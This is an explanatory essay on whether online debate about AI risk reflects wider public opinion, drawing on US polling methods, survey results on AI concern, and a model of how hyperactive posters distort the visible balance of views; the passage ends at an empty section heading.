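# Whether online debate about AI risk reflects or distorts wider public opinion

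## What it means for online debate to reflect public opinion

People debate the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) on social media and in specialist forums, and anyone can read most of what they write. Public opinion is the distribution of views in the whole population, including people who never post about AI, so it is harder to observe. Online debate reflects public opinion if someone who read only the debate would get a roughly correct picture of the population's views, and distorts it if they would get a wrong one.

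Whether online debate reflects public opinion matters to journalists in practice because they can find posts more quickly than survey results. *From the Streets to the Tweets* (Beckers and Strikovic, 2026) reports an experiment with 143 political journalists in Flanders. The journalists rated opinion polls as more representative than references to opinion on Twitter (now X), but a selection of citizens' tweets influenced their own estimates of public opinion most, especially on soft news.

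Campaigners also use social media to understand the public, as McGregor documented in *Taking the Temperature of the Room* through interviews with 13 professionals from the 2016 US presidential campaigns. A group lobbying for AI regulation that does the same may pick a message that appeals to its followers but confuses other people. Legislators have to judge whether voters want an AI bill and which harms they want it to address. AAPOR (2013), the professional association of American pollsters, argued that leaders do better when they know where the public stands, even if they mean to go against it and explain why.

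### Where the debate happens

On X, AI researchers, executives, reporters and politicians reply to one another in short public posts. Reddit is a collection of topic forums whose members vote posts up or down. YouTube has interviews, lectures and explainers about AI, with comments underneath. LessWrong's welcome page describes the site as a community for improving human reasoning and decision-making, and much of the site consists of long, technical arguments about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about advanced AI, founded LessWrong in 2009, according to a history on the EA Forum. The EA Forum (Effective Altruism Forum) serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others and considers reducing AI risk one of them.

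Online platforms differ widely in reach. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried and Park, 2025), found that YouTube was still the most widely used platform and that Reddit was growing. The shares of US adults who ever use each platform were 84% for YouTube, 26% for Reddit and 21% for X, according to PRSA's *The Most Popular Social Media Sites; a New Role for TikTok Influencers* (2026). These figures cover a much broader group than the people who post about AI.

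People use "AI risk" to refer to both existential risk and nearer harms. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Nearer harms include lost jobs and fraud, such as a scammer cloning a relative's voice. A count of worried posts can therefore lump together someone worried about human extinction and someone worried about a call-centre job.

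### Four things to compare

One test of whether an online debate reflects the public is who takes part. If the people posting are younger, more male or more technically trained than the population, the debate fails this test whatever they write. *Using Data from Reddit, Public Deliberation, and Surveys to Measure Public Opinion*, a study of attitudes to self-driving cars, compared traditional surveys with organised public discussions and Reddit posts. It reports that social media was a source of opinions from people with specialised knowledge and an unusual angle on the subject. Those opinions are still useful to a policymaker who knows who holds them.

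The topics of online debate are a separate matter from the opinions expressed in it. They depend on what posters find salient, which may have little to do with what worries their neighbours. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues, as distinct from what they say when asked about it. For example, a woman may tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without having thought about it for a month.

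Online debate can also differ from public opinion in the positions people hold and how strongly they hold them. A debate could contain the right proportion of worried and hopeful people and still mislead if the worried people online are terrified while those offline are only mildly uneasy. The timing can differ too, since online attention may jump on the day a company releases a new model and collapse within days, while concern in the wider population rises slowly over years or barely changes.

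Online debate can accurately reflect how many people worry about AI while misrepresenting what worries them. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 worry about AI, nearly all of them about jobs and scams. Twenty residents post about AI, and twelve of them are worried, which is 60%, the same share as in the whole town. But ten of those twelve write about extinction, so a reporter who relied on the posts would greatly overestimate how many residents worry about it.

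### How surveys measure opinion

Checking whether online debate reflects public opinion requires a measure of opinion that does not depend on who chose to speak. The standard tool is a probability sample, which pollsters draw at random so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the research site Our World in Data, describes the two usual methods in the United States. Some pollsters call randomly generated telephone numbers. Others recruit a standing panel, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses, and survey its members online.

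Random selection lets pollsters calculate how far chance alone is likely to throw off a result. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 1.96 in the formula corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true figure. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1,000 respondents split evenly, where the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 100 people, it is nearly 10 points. The formula does not include the size of the population, so a thousand people can represent a large country, but only if they are selected at random. Applied to ten million online posts, the formula would give a tiny margin of error, but the result would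 be meaningless because the people who wrote the posts selected themselves.

Real samples never match the population exactly, so pollsters weight them. If women make up 51% of adults but 40% of respondents, each woman's answers count for about 1.3 people and each man's for about 0.8. Weighting makes estimates somewhat less precise. The formula gives a margin of 1.3 points for the 5,511 adults in the 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's social media fact sheet, but the published margin is 1.8.

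Many polls use opt-in samples, made up of people who signed up to answer polls, often for small rewards, rather than people selected at random. Pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population. Weighting can correct for age or education, but it can't correct for whatever makes a person join a survey panel unless pollsters can measure that too. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 survey of 29,937 US adults from three opt-in panels and three probability-based panels, which select members at random. All six samples were weighted the same way and checked against 28 official benchmarks. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points on the 25 benchmarks that could be broken down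 by age.

In the best-known recent failure of an opt-in poll, *The Economist* and the pollster YouGov found in December 2023 that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth." Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) reports that the result inflamed argument on social media and made international news. In January 2024 Pew put an identically worded question to its own randomly recruited panel. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3% of under-30s agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

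Pew Research Center's explanation is "bogus respondents", people who click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward and tend to answer yes. Some probably claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions. In an earlier opt-in survey, Pew asked whether respondents were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes.

Respondents who say yes to everything distort estimates of rare opinions most. In the 2021 comparison, 15% of the under-30s in the opt-in samples answered yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions. Suppose that 15% of a sample says yes to everything and that 3% of the sincere respondents hold some view. The poll will report 0.85 × 3 + 15, or about 18%, six times the true figure. If half the sincere respondents hold the view, the same yes-sayers raise the result only from 50% to 57.5%. An opt-in poll can therefore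 give a usable estimate of how many people are worried about AI, but not of how many young adults hold some extreme view of it. Of the 112 studies of AI attitudes from 2014 to 2023 for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

The form of the question matters as much as the sample. A closed-ended question offers a list of answers, and an open-ended one lets people reply in their own words. After the 2008 presidential election, pollsters asked Americans which one issue had mattered most to their vote. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% of people given a list chose the economy. Among those given no list, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. Ferrario and Stantcheva's *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* recommends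 open-ended questions because a list can prompt people to pick something that was not on their minds. However, more people skip open-ended questions, as Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains.

In a Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival. They were answering a closed question that raised the subject for them, so the result measures their position but doesn't show how many would have mentioned human survival themselves. A post on X is closer to an answer to an open question, because the person posting chose the topic. Comparing a count of posts with a closed poll result therefore confuses the topics people raise with the positions they hold.

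### What surveys cannot settle

Surveys are an imperfect benchmark because many people form an answer only when asked. Pollsters have tested this by asking about things they made up. In a 2022 Ipsos poll reported by Dreksler and colleagues, 12% of respondents said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about a politician who did not exist. AI is unfamiliar to much of the public, yet only 11% of the AI survey questions in the same researchers' database offered "don't know" as an answer.

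Survey answers that people give on the spot are probably more informative than they look. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, studied opinions on an invented issue and concluded that people work out what the question is likely to mean and respond to that, rather than answering by "mental coin flip". People who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to offer such pseudo-opinions, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. Pierce and Rose, in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, reanalysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of them had true attitudes on policy. An on-the-spot answer about AI may therefore express something real, such as distrust of technology companies, without being a considered view on extinction or on any particular law.

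Question wording can change survey answers substantially. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned thousands of US casualties, according to Pew Research Center. Even probability panels over-represent politically engaged people. All three in the 2021 comparison overestimated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, and the opt-in samples did better on this measure. People who follow politics closely may well follow AI more closely too. Surveys are therefore good for checking who holds which position, less good for checking what people would bring up unprompted, and poor for tracking attention that rises and falls within a week.

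### Whether public opinion is what people say in public

Some scholars would reject the comparison because they think polls do not measure public opinion. The sociologist Herbert Blumer made this argument in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling*, a paper he read at a conference in December 1947. He argued that society consists of groups with unequal power, such as unions and trade associations, which press their views on decision-makers. Decision-makers attend to the views they judge to have backing, and Blumer took public opinion to be the pattern of views that actually reaches them. He objected that a poll counts an archbishop and an itinerant labourer equally, and cannot show whether either belongs to an organised group or will act on his opinion. Blumer accepted that polls predict elections, because each ballot in an election counts the same.

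In *Social media analysis and public opinion*, Anstead and O'Loughlin (2015) found that political journalists were already equating social media with public opinion during the 2010 British election. They argued that monitoring social media can show how opinions form and shift as people influence one another. By Blumer's standard, public opinion on AI includes a LessWrong essay that a senator's aide reads, but not the unease of a bus driver who has never mentioned it to anyone.

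In *The Citizen as Respondent*, the political scientist Sidney Verba (1996) argued that a democratic government should be able to give every citizen's needs equal consideration, but cannot consider people it does not hear from. The people it does hear from are those who choose to speak up. In Verba's American data, twice as many people held the strongest pro-choice position on abortion as held the strongest pro-life one. But abortion accounted for 58% of the pro-life group's political activity and 11% of the pro-choice group's, so an official who relied on letters and protests would misjudge public opinion.

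Verba did not think it unfair in itself that people who care more are heard more, since strong preferences ought to carry more weight. The problem arises when people stay silent because they lack the means to speak. Families on welfare were more than twice as likely as Social Security pensioners to report serious trouble meeting basic needs, yet the pensioners were three times as likely to have taken political action over their benefits. Surely some of the people who are silent about AI online do not care, and others care but have no followers, little spare time and no taste for arguing with strangers.

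Blumer had anticipated an objection of this kind and called it a plea for what public opinion ought to be. His account is hard to fault as a description of what reaches legislators, but it has a serious flaw as a definition. If public opinion is whatever reaches legislators, then what reaches them can never misrepresent the public, even when it comes only from a well-organised minority. Blumer and Verba were closer in practice than their definitions suggest. Blumer allowed that a poll could serve as a "corrective supplement" to the views that groups press on officials. Verba did not want government by survey, but he wanted polls so that officials would at least know when activists did not speak for everyone else.

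## What representative surveys find about AI risk

More American adults are worried than hopeful about AI, however pollsters word the question. Roser collected five surveys from 2026 that used probability samples, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
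| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 39% more harm than good, 52% equal amounts, 9% more good |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% more harm than good, 34% more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | October 9–13 | 2,545 | More negative than positive, with 17% "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good" |

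Pollsters ask people to judge different things. Pew asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Gallup asked about harm and good to society, Quinnipiac about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives, and Ipsos whether AI is good or bad for society. None of these questions mentions extinction or loss of control. Someone frustrated by customer-service chatbots can truthfully answer that they are more concerned than excited, so these figures measure general unease about AI rather than belief in any particular danger.

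### How a middle option changes the figures

Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked people to weigh AI's harm against its good, but only Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an answer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults chose that answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) did not offer it, and 11% of respondents gave no opinion.

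If the two surveys measured the same attitude, matching Quinnipiac's result would require about 16 points of Gallup's middle group to choose more harm, 25 to choose more good and 11 to give no opinion. This would mean that people in the middle lean slightly towards AI when a pollster makes them choose. The estimate is rough because Quinnipiac asked by telephone about daily life, while Gallup asked online about society, and people may expect AI to be better for them than for the country.

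The middle option strongly affects how one-sided opinion looks. Roser notes that Pew's negative answers outnumber its positive ones by more than five to one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the ratio is about 1.6 to one. Campaigners who want to show a public revolt against AI will quote Pew and AI companies will prefer Quinnipiac, though both polls describe the same population. Both found more negative answers than positive ones, so the direction of opinion is much better established than the ratio.

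Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern in two separate questions. It found that 80% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must be both concerned and excited. Strong feelings were much more lopsided, with 38% very concerned and 6% very excited.

Opinion also depends on what people imagine AI doing. In the same poll, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education and 27% expected the reverse. Americans were almost evenly divided on health care, at 45% and 43%. A general question about AI averages over these uses, and respondents decide which one to think about.

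### Whether concern is rising

Polls show different trends. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of adults in Pew's surveys who are more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew described AI somewhat differently in 2021, so that year's figure is not perfectly comparable. In Gallup's polls, the share who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose back to 39%. In Quinnipiac's, it rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, partly because fewer people had no opinion.

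People can therefore cite good polls to claim either that concern is surging or that it has been flat for three years. The results may conflict because the questions differed. A person's mood about AI can stay the same while they become more convinced that it does harm.

Pew's overall figure stayed flat while opposite shifts in two age groups offset each other. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. If a forum full of students turned against AI over those years, it would have reflected the trend in its own age group well but given the false impression that the whole population had changed.

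Questions about the speed of AI development produce steadier results. In an October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In February, 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026), which polls an opt-in panel, asked a similar question in May and found that 71% thought the pace too fast.

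Many Americans keep to the view that AI is moving too fast even when a pollster mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll with a near-identical title, published on September 30, found that 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. But the drawback in these questions is vague, and respondents did not have to weigh slower development against a specific loss, such as missing out on a cheaper medicine or losing a contract.

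### Jobs, misuse and human survival

Job loss is the harm from AI that most Americans expect. In Pew's June survey, 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's survey, which asked about the next ten years, 79% expected fewer jobs. In Quinnipiac's March survey, which didn't specify a period, 70% did.

Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers have that worry about technology in general, up seven points from a year earlier. Most concern about jobs is therefore about the country or other people, which may help explain why it doesn't dominate the answers when pollsters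 ask about national problems.

The 73% figure on human survival is usually not read carefully enough. In September, Quinnipiac asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Because the question says "could potentially", a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Roser takes the result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if it means they don't rule it out, but Quinnipiac did not ask how likely they think it is.

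*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several surveys in which the public considered catastrophic outcomes from AI unlikely, as well as polls in which around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI. These findings are compatible because people can worry about events they don't expect to happen, such as a house fire.

Another reason for caution is that some people may be alarmed about AI in general and say so whichever danger the interviewer names. In March, Quinnipiac found 38% of adults very concerned about AI in general, the same share that was very concerned about human survival six months later. These were different samples, and the match may be a coincidence.

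People who worry about human survival may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Much writing on existential risk is about AI systems that escape human control. An author in that tradition who cites the 73% as agreement is probably counting many people who are thinking of terrorists, governments or companies. Still, 33% is a large share for an idea that many people know mainly from films.

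### What people name without prompting

Few Americans name AI when pollsters ask about the country's problems without mentioning it. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 randomly selected American adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents could name more than one problem. Government and poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12%, and the economy in general and the cost of living with 11% each. The category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", rounded to zero, as it had in every earlier month of 2026 except April, when it reached 1%.

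That category is an imperfect measure of AI's salience. It may include worries about phones or social media, and may miss worries about AI that Gallup filed under other categories. The most obvious of these is unemployment, but only 1% of respondents in July named unemployment or jobs, so the total would still have been tiny even if all of them had been thinking of AI.

In the same month, Pew asked registered voters a different open-ended question, about which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates in their district discuss. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer that at least 4% of them gave, and AI is not among them. The listed answers were economic issues (29%), government ethics and reform (9%), immigration (7%), health care (5%), foreign policy (4%) and Donald Trump (4%).

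Fear of AI looks much greater when surveys give respondents a list of possible fears than when they ask for the country's biggest problem, which hardly anyone says is AI. Chapman University asks Americans how much they fear each of many things, and Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes the results from spring 2026. AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, and both ranked above climate change. This was the first year that fears about AI made the top ten.

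AI can have low salience and still outrank other prominent issues. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm led by David Shor, found AI to be a bigger election issue for voters than guns, climate change or abortion. In Gallup's July figures, abortion and the environment, including climate change, had only 1% each, and guns rounded to zero, so an issue can overtake all three and remain far behind the cost of living. An AP-NORC survey before the November midterm elections put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which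 left about three in ten for all other issues.

Open-ended questions about "the most important problem" probably understate how much people think about AI, because someone can think about it every week and still name inflation. But search data also suggest that AI risk gets little public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google-style searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through a series of well-publicised warnings, including the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

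Data centres, a more tangible issue than AI risk, do come up in local politics. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Given a list of three possible reasons, opponents chose electricity costs most often (72%), then water use (64%) and noise (41%). A count of posts against AI could therefore include many from people who are worried about their electricity bills rather than AI risk.

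### Which warnings people find persuasive

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings about AI would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 people in the United States compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

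Each respondent answered 15 questions. A question displayed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Over the whole test a respondent therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18). Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, the score for a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

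A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often. Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children came second and had the most consistent results. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score.

According to the abstract, existential risk was the worst-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could change the average considerably. A mental health message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality did so badly that, without it, the theme's average rose to about zero. Better-written messages on existential risk might also have done better, although the researchers report that theme mattered more than style.

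This test ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't measure how many people worry about extinction. Because each question asked for the most and least compelling message, even a respondent who found all 18 alarming had to choose a least compelling one 15 times. A theme can finish last and still concern most of the public. Read this way, the result fits the polls well, because 73% of people can say they are concerned about human survival and still find a message about their children's safety a better reason to write to Congress.

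The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, were open about wanting to mobilise the public. They argue that campaigns about everyday harms can create "policy demand" for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey, so they had some stake in the outcome. But they accept that existential risk is real, so they had no obvious motive to make it look unpersuasive. The sample came from opt-in panels, which is a moderate weakness for a comparison between messages.

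Their explanation for why existential risk ranked low is less certain than the ranking itself. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience, but the message test was not designed to separate these causes. The focus groups also complicated the case for talking about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

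### Party, sex, income and knowledge

Concern about AI is common in both major US parties, but Democrats have replaced Republicans as the more concerned party. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were nearly level, with Democrats at 51% and Republicans at 50%. In 2026 the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans, according to Roser. The gap between the parties therefore shifted by about 22 points from 2023 to 2026, while the national figure was 52% in both years.

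The size of the party gap depends on which answers are counted. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI. The gap was nearly twice as large for those who were very concerned, at 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. The parties were closer on the pace of development, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans telling YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. A reporter could use these figures to describe the issue as either bipartisan or increasingly partisan.

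Views on AI also differ by sex and income. Quinnipiac found that 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about it. Just over half of people in households earning more than $200,000 were excited about AI, compared with 29% in households earning less than $50,000. If well-paid men write most of the posts, online debate should therefore be more enthusiastic than the public, unless people who post differ in other ways that make them less enthusiastic.

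People who feel well informed about AI seem to hold stronger views in both directions. Half of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be excited, at 44% compared with 12%. Chapman's survey, however, found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. The two results need not conflict, because using a chatbot every day is different from following the news about AI, but they make it hard to guess the views of online posters from their familiarity with AI alone.

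### Other countries

Nearly all of these figures describe Americans, and opinion elsewhere can differ. Before their message test, Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a separate survey from June 2025 of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Overall, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, while only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, so the combination of wide concern and low priority is not unique to the United States.

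The same researchers also cite a 2025 summary of Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robotics in the workplace favourably. However, 84% said that AI needed careful management to protect privacy and keep workplace decisions transparent. The researchers suggest stronger labour protections as a likely reason for the optimism. They may be right, but a question about robots and productivity also encourages more favourable answers than Pew's question about daily life. Comparing polls that asked different questions can't separate the two explanations.

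Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading concerns. Americans put politics first, as did people in only eight other countries.

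### A benchmark for online debate

In late 2026, about half of Americans were more worried than hopeful about AI, one in ten were enthusiastic, and most of the rest had mixed feelings. Around two-thirds thought AI was developing too fast, and at least seven in ten expected it to lead to job losses. When asked, most said they were concerned about AI's risk to human survival, though more feared people misusing AI than AI acting on its own. But when asked about the country's problems in general, at most about one in a hundred mentioned technology.

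## How a few active users come to look like the majority

A view held by one person in ten can fill most of an online discussion, even if every account belongs to a real person and everyone is sincere. Some people post far more than others, platforms show some posts to far more readers, and readers then judge what everyone thinks by what they have seen.

### The visible share of a view

Suppose that a fraction *f* of people hold some view about AI. On average they post *r* times as often as everyone else, and each of their posts reaches *m* times as many readers. The visible share *S* is the proportion of post views that go to posts expressing that view:

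*S* = *f·r·m* / (*f·r·m* + (1 − *f*))

In a group of 1,000 people with *f* = 10%, *r* = 10 and *m* = 2, the 100 people who hold the opinion write ten posts each, and each post gets 200 views, for a total of 200,000. The other 900 people write one post each, and each post gets 100 views, for a total of 90,000. Posts expressing the opinion therefore get 69% of the 290,000 views. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2 and 2 / (2 + 0.9) = 0.69. Someone scrolling through these posts could easily conclude that about 70% of people hold the opinion, when only 10% do.

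The relationship is simpler when written as odds:

*S* / (1 − *S*) = *r·m* × *f* / (1 − *f*)

A view's odds on the screen are its odds in the population multiplied by *r·m*. Unless everyone or no one holds the view, *S* equals *f* only when *r·m* = 1. This happens if all groups post equally often and reach equally many readers per post, or if the two differences cancel out, as when people who post ten times as often get a tenth of the readers per post. A minority view takes up more than half of what people see once *r·m* exceeds (1 − *f*) / *f*, which is 9 for a view with 10% support and 99 for a view with 1%.

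Nobody can work backwards from *S* to *f* without knowing *r·m*. If 69% of what people see expresses some view, its true support could be almost anything:

| *r·m* | True share of people who hold the view |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 100 | 2% |

Collecting more posts does not show which row of the table applies. Trends in *S* are just as ambiguous. If the 100 people in the example start posting twice as often after a frightening news story, *S* rises from 69% to 82% even though nobody has changed their mind.

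The formula divides people into those who hold a view and those who don't, doesn't account for how strongly they hold it, and treats every post as a plain statement of what its author thinks. It still covers people who never post, because *r* compares averages. When *f* refers to all US adults, the roughly four in five who do not use X count as posting there zero times.

### Who does the posting

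In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of US adults on Twitter produced 97% of tweets by US adults. Per person, that is 97 times as many as the other three quarters produced. Pew also found that the median user in the active quarter posted 65 times a month, while the median user among the rest did not post at all.

Political posting seems to be even more concentrated. Jay Van Bavel, who reviewed the research with Claire Robertson and Kareena del Rosario in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024; abstract in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*), says in a passage quoted on the blog Birchtree that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. Just before the 2020 election, 70% of US social media users told Pew that they never or rarely posted about political and social issues, and 9% said they often did, as the think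 tank AEI reports. In news comments, according to *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), participation was most unequal under political stories, and it became more unequal as a story became more popular. Comment sections may therefore be least representative of readers on the most popular stories.

Lisa Oswald and four co-authors call this the production-consumption gap, and in *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) they describe it as a consistent finding across time, platforms and cultures. They compare visible posts to the part of an iceberg above water, from which both citizens and researchers draw wrong conclusions about the rest. The paper synthesizes earlier studies and has no new data, so it's only as strong as those studies, but the concentration of posting among a few users is one of the best-established findings in this field.

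A figure like 97 to 1 is easy to misread, however, because it compares busy users with quiet ones, whereas *r* compares people who hold a view with people who don't. If busy and quiet users had the same opinions, *r* would be 1 and the concentration wouldn't distort the mix of opinions in the posts. Suppose instead that 30% of the busiest quarter of users hold some view and only 10% of the rest do, which makes 15% of all users. If the busiest quarter writes 97% of the posts, about 29% of posts will express that view, so *r* is only about 2.4. Reading the posts is almost the same as polling the busiest quarter, and how misleading that is depends on how much their opinions differ from everyone else's.

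The most active users seem to hold more extreme opinions than the general population, according to earlier research cited by Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*. In their own experiment, they studied how people become active or silent. They recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit, randomly assigned them to six private forums, and invited them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in 2024. Of these participants, 331 wrote at least one comment, for a total of 5,819 comments.

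People who thought the discussion was toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were more likely to write nothing. But among those who did write, people who saw the discussion as toxic and the group as polarised wrote more. Heavy commenters also tended to be men, to be interested in politics and to see their own opinions as further from the group's. A hostile atmosphere may therefore drive some people away and provoke others to write more. Heavy commenting could also lead people to see the discussion as toxic, since those who argue a lot will attract more hostile replies. Because the comments were mostly civil, the experiment can't show how much stronger these effects would be in a vicious argument.

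The researchers also tried to get quiet people to speak by paying participants in two of the forums $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment. This made participation only moderately more equal, and reminders to stay civil in two other forums had no detectable effect. Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* quotes Oswald as saying, "We can't expect everyone to participate online." Participants whose comments had received more upvotes than downvotes tended to comment more the next day, so a forum's existing members can influence who keeps commenting.

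Fear of being outnumbered is another reason for silence. The "spiral of silence" is a theory that people keep quiet when they believe they are in the minority, which makes their view look rarer and leads more of them to keep quiet. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) tested this theory with 439 survey responses from members of twelve political forums on Reddit. Members who thought most of the forum disagreed with them stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as members who thought they were in the majority. The researchers asked only about topics that members considered acceptable to discuss, so people were not just obeying the forum's rules.

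On r/politics, a large Reddit forum for US political news, 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal, but 74.4% of the links they shared had a liberal slant. With these figures, the odds formula gives an *r·m* of about 2. This estimate is rough because members can link only to news outlets the forum has approved, and an article's slant may not match the politics of the person who shared it.

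In this case the distortion made a majority look bigger, whereas in the 10% example it made a minority look like a majority. The two effects can combine when a view that is rare in the country is the majority view in one forum, because the people who keep quiet there will be those who agree with the rest of the country.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a case from 2019, when a racist photograph of the governor of Virginia surfaced. Condemnation on social media looked universal, and leading politicians demanded that the governor resign. A poll then found that most Virginians, and Black Virginians especially, preferred that the governor stay in office.

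### Which posts people see

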